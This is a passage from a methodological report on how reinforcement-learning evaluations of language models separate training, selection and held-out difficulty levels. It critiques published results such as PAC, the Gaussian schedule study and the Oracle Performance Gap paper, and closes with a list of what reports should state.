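A model is very unlikely to succeed on private games by recalling solutions, although ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks from the semi-private set because its tasks pass through developers' servers. Private games are held-out items in this report's terms, but they need not come from a held-out level, because a developer can train on similar games of the same difficulty. ARC Prize describes how a model could invent tasks in the style of the benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning from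 successful attempts, possibly for millions of tasks.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Those benchmarks use coloured grids, which the test software encodes as numbers. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the correct colours in its working, though the prompt didn't name the benchmark or give the key. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much or at what difficulty.

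ARC Prize tries to keep systems prepared specially for the new games off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, describes Astra as a step change in solving novel environments. Each private game was very probably new to Astra, but the score doesn't show whether Astra had practised on hundreds of similar ones.

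### From a failure to a claim about training

Many decisions don't require knowing what a model trained on. A company choosing which work to give a model needs to know where the model fails now, on tasks like the company's own and with the software it will use. OpenAI's 25% success rate on serving code is a good reason to check that work closely, whatever the model trained on. But the rate is much weaker evidence of how to fix the failures. More training on hard tasks might help if the developer had left them out, but would do little if the model had already trained on them without ever succeeding.

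To test transfer, an outsider would need to know which tasks the developer trained on, what share were at each difficulty level, and how the model scored before reward training. Even then, similar tasks might have appeared in pretraining, which is why some researchers pretrain small models from scratch. If a model is openly released, outsiders can run further reward training on levels they choose, as most of the experiments in earlier sections did. They then know exactly what that last stage of training left out, but they don't measure the effect of the developer's own training, which is already part of the model they start from.

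## When evaluation difficulty bins should not be treated as training distributions

Evaluators often group test tasks into difficulty bins, such as "easy", "moderate" and "very hard", and report a model's average score for each. A training distribution sets the probability of drawing a training task from each difficulty level. That probability may be zero and may change during training. The scores for the bins don't show whether, or how often, training drew tasks from those levels.

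Evaluation difficulty bins are easy to confuse with training distributions because researchers often use the same names for both. Parashar and colleagues call their difficulty levels trivial, easy, medium and hard in both training and test results. Their Countdown results have a fifth column for the left-out level. Their results on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems, have only the four columns. Training included all four levels, so none of the AQuA results measure performance on a left-out level, even though the items in the "hard" column were held out.

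One way to tell whether a difficulty bin was used for training, selection or testing is to ask what could have changed if its tasks had been swapped for others of the same difficulty before the experiment began. If the trained policy could have been different, the bin was used for training. If training would have produced the same policies but the researchers might have reported a different one, the bin was used for selection. If only the score could have changed, the bin was used only for testing.

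### What PAC's four columns contain

Yu and colleagues report scores for PAC and other schedules in four columns, from simple to extremely hard, averaged over three kinds of puzzle. The columns do not show which levels were used in training, so readers need the description of the data to find out. For each kind of puzzle, training had 10,000 puzzles at each of levels 1 to 3, and the test had 200 other puzzles at each of levels 1 to 4. The first three columns therefore measure performance on new puzzles at levels used in training, and only the fourth measures performance on a level left out of training.

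The 10,000 puzzles per level are not a training distribution either, because they are only the pool that training could draw from. The schedule set how often it drew from each combination of puzzle type and level. Each update used 256 puzzles. For the first 50 updates, the schedule drew evenly from the nine combinations, about 1,400 times from each. Over the remaining 450 updates, the proportions depended on how the policy was learning.

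Pool size can be a misleading guide to how often tasks are used in training. In Yu and colleagues' other experiment, Knights and Knaves puzzles made up about a tenth of the pool (2,700 puzzles, against 11,499 mathematics problems and 12,458 programming tasks). The reported sampling shares imply that these puzzles supplied about 40% of the tasks over the full 400-update run. Each puzzle came up about 15 times on average, and each mathematics problem about three times.

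### Settings chosen by test score

A bin can influence the result without supplying a single training task. Parashar and colleagues state that they report the best of three settings of their Gaussian schedule, and they describe no separate validation set for making the choice. These are the percentages solved by Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct at the hardest trained level and at the left-out level:

| Setting (β, σ) | Countdown, 5 numbers (trained) | Countdown, 6 numbers (left out) | Blocksworld, 6 steps (trained) | Blocksworld, 8 steps (left out) |
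|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75 | 18.9 | 7.3 | 32.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 41.0 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The main comparison uses the middle setting for Countdown and the first for Blocksworld. The training updates used no six-number puzzles, but the policy representing the method may have been chosen based on scores on those puzzles.

In this case, the choice probably did little harm. The setting that scored best at the left-out level also scored best at the hardest trained level, in this table and in all nine of the paper's combinations of model and task, so a researcher who looked only at the hardest trained level would have picked the same policies.

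The comparison with other schedules is uneven because the uniform mix and the fixed curriculum were each tried once, while the Gaussian schedule was tried with three settings. Those three settings average 12.2% on six-number puzzles, close to the fixed curriculum's 12.6%. The 19.2% is a fair estimate for someone who can do three runs and has a way to choose among them. Someone who picked a setting in advance could easily have done worse than the fixed curriculum.

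Choosing a setting by its test score also favors settings that scored well by chance. Suppose three settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of the three scores will exceed the true value by about 2.7 points on average, and the highest of ten by about 5.

Yu and colleagues faced a similar choice in PAC, which estimates progress from the last 16 updates. They state that they used test scores only for reporting, not to tune the schedule. At the left-out level, the average score was 23.8% with a window of 4 updates, 30.2% with 16, 29.6% with 32, 27.1% with 64, and about 24% with 128 or 256. Random sampling scored 25.5%, so PAC's advantage depends on the window length.

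This comparison is a harmless check of the method's sensitivity if the researchers chose 16 before making it. If they chose 16 afterwards, the left-out level was part of the selection. The numbers would look the same either way, so readers have to rely on the researchers' account of the order of events or on a plan published beforehand.

### Hard tasks inside the reward

Tasks can also shape a policy without appearing in its prompts. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write tools, small programs that a language model can call. They used 13 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. In half of the training tasks, the policy sees four solved examples of one kind of puzzle, then writes a Python function and a description of its inputs. A second model, periodically updated to match the policy,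 uses the tool on 16 further questions. The share it answers correctly is part of the reward.

The hardest level is part of training, even though the four examples in the prompt come from easier levels. The 16 questions used to compute the reward come from the hardest level, so a tool that works only on small cases earns little reward, and training makes the policy less likely to write such tools. Different hard questions could have led to a different policy.

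Tam and colleagues intended this because they wanted to reward tools that extend beyond their examples. Their policy scores 85.2% at the hardest level on the 13 trained kinds of puzzle. Training included that level, so even if the test questions are new, the score doesn't measure performance on a held-out difficulty level.

The same experiment includes a cleaner test of transfer to new kinds of puzzle. The policy scored 79.9% on ten kinds that training never used, compared with 76.5% for the best method that had the same model write tools without extra training. To test transfer to a held-out difficulty level as well, the experimenters could compute the reward on middle levels and save the hardest for the final evaluation.

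### Why failed tasks seem to improve on a second test

Grouping tasks by a model's own pass rate can make the model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model attempts each task eight times, and a researcher puts the tasks it failed every time into a "very hard" bin, trains the model and tests it again. The starting score in that bin is 0% by construction, but some of the tasks are there only because the model was unlucky, so the score can rise on the second test even if training had no effect.

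The size of the effect depends on how pass rates vary across tasks. If they are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average pass rate of tasks that succeeded s times in n attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid s \text{ successes in } n] = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For tasks that failed eight times out of eight, this is 1/10. The table gives the results for an unchanged model.

| Successes in the first 8 attempts | Score from those attempts | Expected score on a second test |
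|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 75% | 70% |
| 8 | 100% | 90% |

The hardest bin appears to gain 10 points and the easiest appears to lose 10 because of regression to the mean. A reader could mistake this for an effect of training and conclude that the model had learned to solve hard tasks and forgotten some easy ones. The apparent gain on hard tasks is even larger if we count the tasks solved at least once. In a second set of eight attempts, the unchanged model would solve about 47% of the tasks in the hardest bin by that measure.

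Subtracting a standard 10 points wouldn't fix this, because real pass rates are rarely uniformly distributed. If half of all tasks are impossible for the model and the pass rates of the rest are uniformly distributed, the expected score in the hardest bin is only 1%. More attempts per task also reduce the error. If pass rates are uniformly distributed, tasks that the model fails in all 64 of 64 attempts have an expected pass rate of 1.5%.

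The remedy is to sort the tasks into bins using one set of attempts, then score both the untrained and the trained model on new attempts under the same conditions. If the untrained model gets 10% in the hardest bin on the new attempts and the trained model gets 14%, training added 4 points, not 14.

Parashar and colleagues did something close to this with AQuA. They sorted questions using the results of 20 sampled attempts, but the untrained model's reported scores come from a separate test without random sampling. It scored 2.6% on the hardest group, and gains measured from that figure don't include the sorting error. Levels set by a puzzle generator avoid the problem entirely because the model's luck doesn't affect which bin a puzzle goes into.

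### Weights and sampling error

An average over bins depends on the weight that each bin gets. If a policy scores 90% on easy tasks, 60% on moderate ones and 10% on very hard ones, its average with equal weights is 53%. If 70% of the tasks that people bring to it are easy, 25% are moderate and 5% are very hard, it will solve 78.5% of them. The choice of weights can even change which of two policies looks better:

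| Policy | Easy | Moderate | Very hard | Equal weights | 70/25/5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 10 | 53.3 | 78.5 |
| B | 84 | 60 | 25 | 56.3 | 75.1 |

Researchers often make bins the same size so that each has enough tasks for a precise score. If they drew 600 test tasks in the proportions that people bring them, only 30 would be very hard, which is too few. With equal bins, they can score each bin and then weight the scores to suit the question. This works if the tasks within each bin resemble the ones people bring.

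Reweighting can't predict the effect of training on a 70/25/5 mix, because it holds an existing policy's scores fixed. Training on a different mix would produce a different policy with different scores.

Each bin's score also has a sampling error. If a policy solves 30% of 200 tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 6 points either way, from 24% to 36%. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 2,000 tasks.

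For a single policy, PAC's average over the 600 left-out puzzles has an interval of nearly 4 points either way. Yu and colleagues' standard deviation of about 1 point across training runs doesn't include the luck of which puzzles are in the test, because every run was tested on the same ones. Some of that luck cancels when two policies are compared on the same puzzles, because an unusually easy set helps both. Calculating how much cancels would require the results for each puzzle.

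The hardest AQuA group seems to contain only 38 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/38. On this group, Parashar and colleagues report 34.2% for their Gaussian schedule and 21.0% for a uniform mix, which would be 13 correct answers against 8. Models trained with the other two Gaussian settings solved 9 and 10. A lead of five questions for the best of three settings is weak evidence that the schedule helps on hard questions.

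### When training on a bin is legitimate

A developer who finds that a model solves only 10% of very hard tasks may reasonably want to train on such tasks. The 10% remains a valid measurement of the old model if the developer took it before training began. The new model has to be tested on new tasks, and even then its score does not show how it performs on a difficulty level left out of training, because very hard tasks are now part of the training distribution. A puzzle generator can produce new tasks in seconds, but people may need months to write and check new contest problems.

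Training on test tasks can also be a declared diagnostic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, did this to examine benchmarks (they are a different group from the designers of SEC). They trained one copy of a model with GRPO on a benchmark's training set and another, the "oracle", on its test set, and then tested both on the test set. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the oracle's lead as a share of its score:

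$$\text{OPG} = \frac{\text{score after training on the test set} - \text{score after training on the training set}}{\text{score after training on the test set}}$$

The models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The benchmarks were MATH, GSM8K, DeepScaler (contest mathematics) and HeadQA (questions from Spanish medical examinations). The figures are percentages of test questions solved.

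| Benchmark and model | Untrained | Trained on training set | Trained on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA, 3B | 55.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage, and the OPG never exceeded 1.1%. It also stayed below 2% with another training algorithm, another model family and other kinds of question. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen questions is no longer enough to judge how well reward-trained models generalise.

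The small OPG can also be read more favourably: what the model learned from the training questions carried over almost fully to the test questions, which offered little to memorise because GRPO never shows the model the reference answer. On this reading, a small OPG is evidence that the model generalises to held-out questions, but not to held-out difficulty levels, because a benchmark's training and test sets usually cover the same range of difficulty.

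Chen and colleagues contrast this with imitation training, where the gap was between 5% and 36%. However, these gaps are a poor guide to how much a model gains from seeing the test, partly because imitation often damaged the models. The 3B model solved 62.2% of MATH before training and only 40.0% after imitating solutions to the test questions. For HeadQA, the scores reported for imitation on the test set are identical to the untrained scores at both model sizes, which suggests a copying error.

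### The OPG study's difficulty results

Chen and colleagues also trained specialists, each on a single difficulty level of MATH. They didn't use the benchmark's own labels. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned five levels from a written guide that ranged from direct use of a basic rule to reasoning from axioms. They then tested each specialist on the training problems from all five levels. These are the percentages for the 7B model, with bold for problems that the specialist had trained on:

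| Trained on | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 95.5 | 87.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 52.0 |
| Level 1 | **97.0** | 90.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 52.0 |
| Level 2 | 94.0 | **91.5** | 82.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| Level 3 | 95.5 | 91.0 | **83.5** | 72.5 | 56.5 |
| Level 4 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 81.0 | **80.0** | 57.0 |
| Level 5 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 73.0 | **64.0** |

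The specialists have nearly equal averages over the five levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but their level-5 scores range from 52% to 64%. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that benchmarks should report scores by difficulty. They also find that a specialist's lead at its own level tends to be larger at harder levels, rising from 2.6 points at level 1 to 9.1 at level 5.

Every bold figure comes from practised problems and every other trained figure comes from a held-out level, so the grid has no scores for new problems at a level the model trained on. The 9.1 points could therefore come from practice at level 5 or from having trained on those exact problems. A separate test with new questions helps slightly to distinguish the two. The 7B model trained on level 5 solved 52.5% of that test's level-5 questions, compared with 50.0% for the untrained model. The test appears to have 40 questions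 per level, so the difference is one question. On the practised problems, training had added 12 points. Forty questions are too few to rule out a real gain of several points, but much of the specialist's lead may come from having seen the problems before.

Training on level 1 or level 5 did not improve scores on the other level. The level-5 specialist scores 94.5% on level 1, where the untrained model scores 95.5%, and the level-1 specialist scores 52.0% on level 5, the same as the untrained model. Chen and colleagues also argue, from the gap between the two specialists' scores, that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones but not the reverse. That gap comes from the difficulty of the questions.

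The 3B model's results better support training on hard problems. On the new questions, the model averaged 78.5% after training on level 4 or 5, 72.0% after training on level 1 or 2, and 69.0% before training. But the researchers chose each trained model's checkpoint by its average on these same questions, which inflates the trained scores but not the untrained one. The 3B model's grid has more problems per level and doesn't show the same benefit: after training on level 4, the level-5 score was 43.0%, compared with 43.5% before training.

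### What a report must state

Someone who claims that a policy carries over to a held-out level should give readers enough information to check it:

- How the researchers ranked difficulty and where they drew the boundaries. For pass-rate levels, this includes which model made the attempts, how many it made, and whether the scores come from fresh ones.
- How many times training drew tasks from each level. The size of each pool isn't enough, and an adaptive schedule needs counts from the actual run.
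- Which tasks the reward depended on, including any that never appeared in a prompt.
- Whether each column of results contains training tasks, held-out items or a held-out level.
- How the researchers chose settings and checkpoints, on which tasks, and what the rejected candidates scored.
- The number of tasks and attempts in each bin, the number of training runs, and the untrained model's score under the same conditions.
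- The weights behind any average.
- What the researchers know about similar tasks in the model's earlier training, even if the answer is "nothing".

Yu and colleagues report much of this for PAC, including the pools, the number of test puzzles and the spread between training runs, but their tables of final scores omit the untrained models. Readers can use those tables to compare schedules at the left-out level, but not to see how much any schedule improved a model's score.

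Publishing results for each task would also help readers resolve contradictions. For Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on Countdown, Parashar and colleagues report a score of 32.3% for the Gaussian schedule at the left-out level in one table, but a best score of 19.4% across the three settings in another. The first table's five scores for the uniform mix reappear in the second as scores for a Gaussian schedule. If the model's answers were published and labelled by run, readers could check which label is correct.
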